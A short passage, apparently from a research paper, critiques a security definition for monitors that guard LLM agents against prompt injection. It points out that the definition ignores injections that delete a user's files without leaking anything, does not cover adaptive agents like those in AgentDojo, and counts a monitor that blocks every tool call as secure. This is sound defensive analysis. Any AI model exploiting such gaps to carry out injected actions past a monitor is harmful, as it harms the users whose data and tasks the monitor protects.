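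Dongol's definition covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes Alice's files without revealing anything isn't a violation. It also doesn't apply to agents that choose each tool call as they go, like those in AgentDojo, because they have no fixed plan and so no reference agent. The monitor can also prevent the agent from finishing the user's task. For example, an assistant that loses its email tool on reading a message can't reply to it. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that blocks every call is perfectly secure by this definition, so a separate test is needed to check whether the agent does its job.
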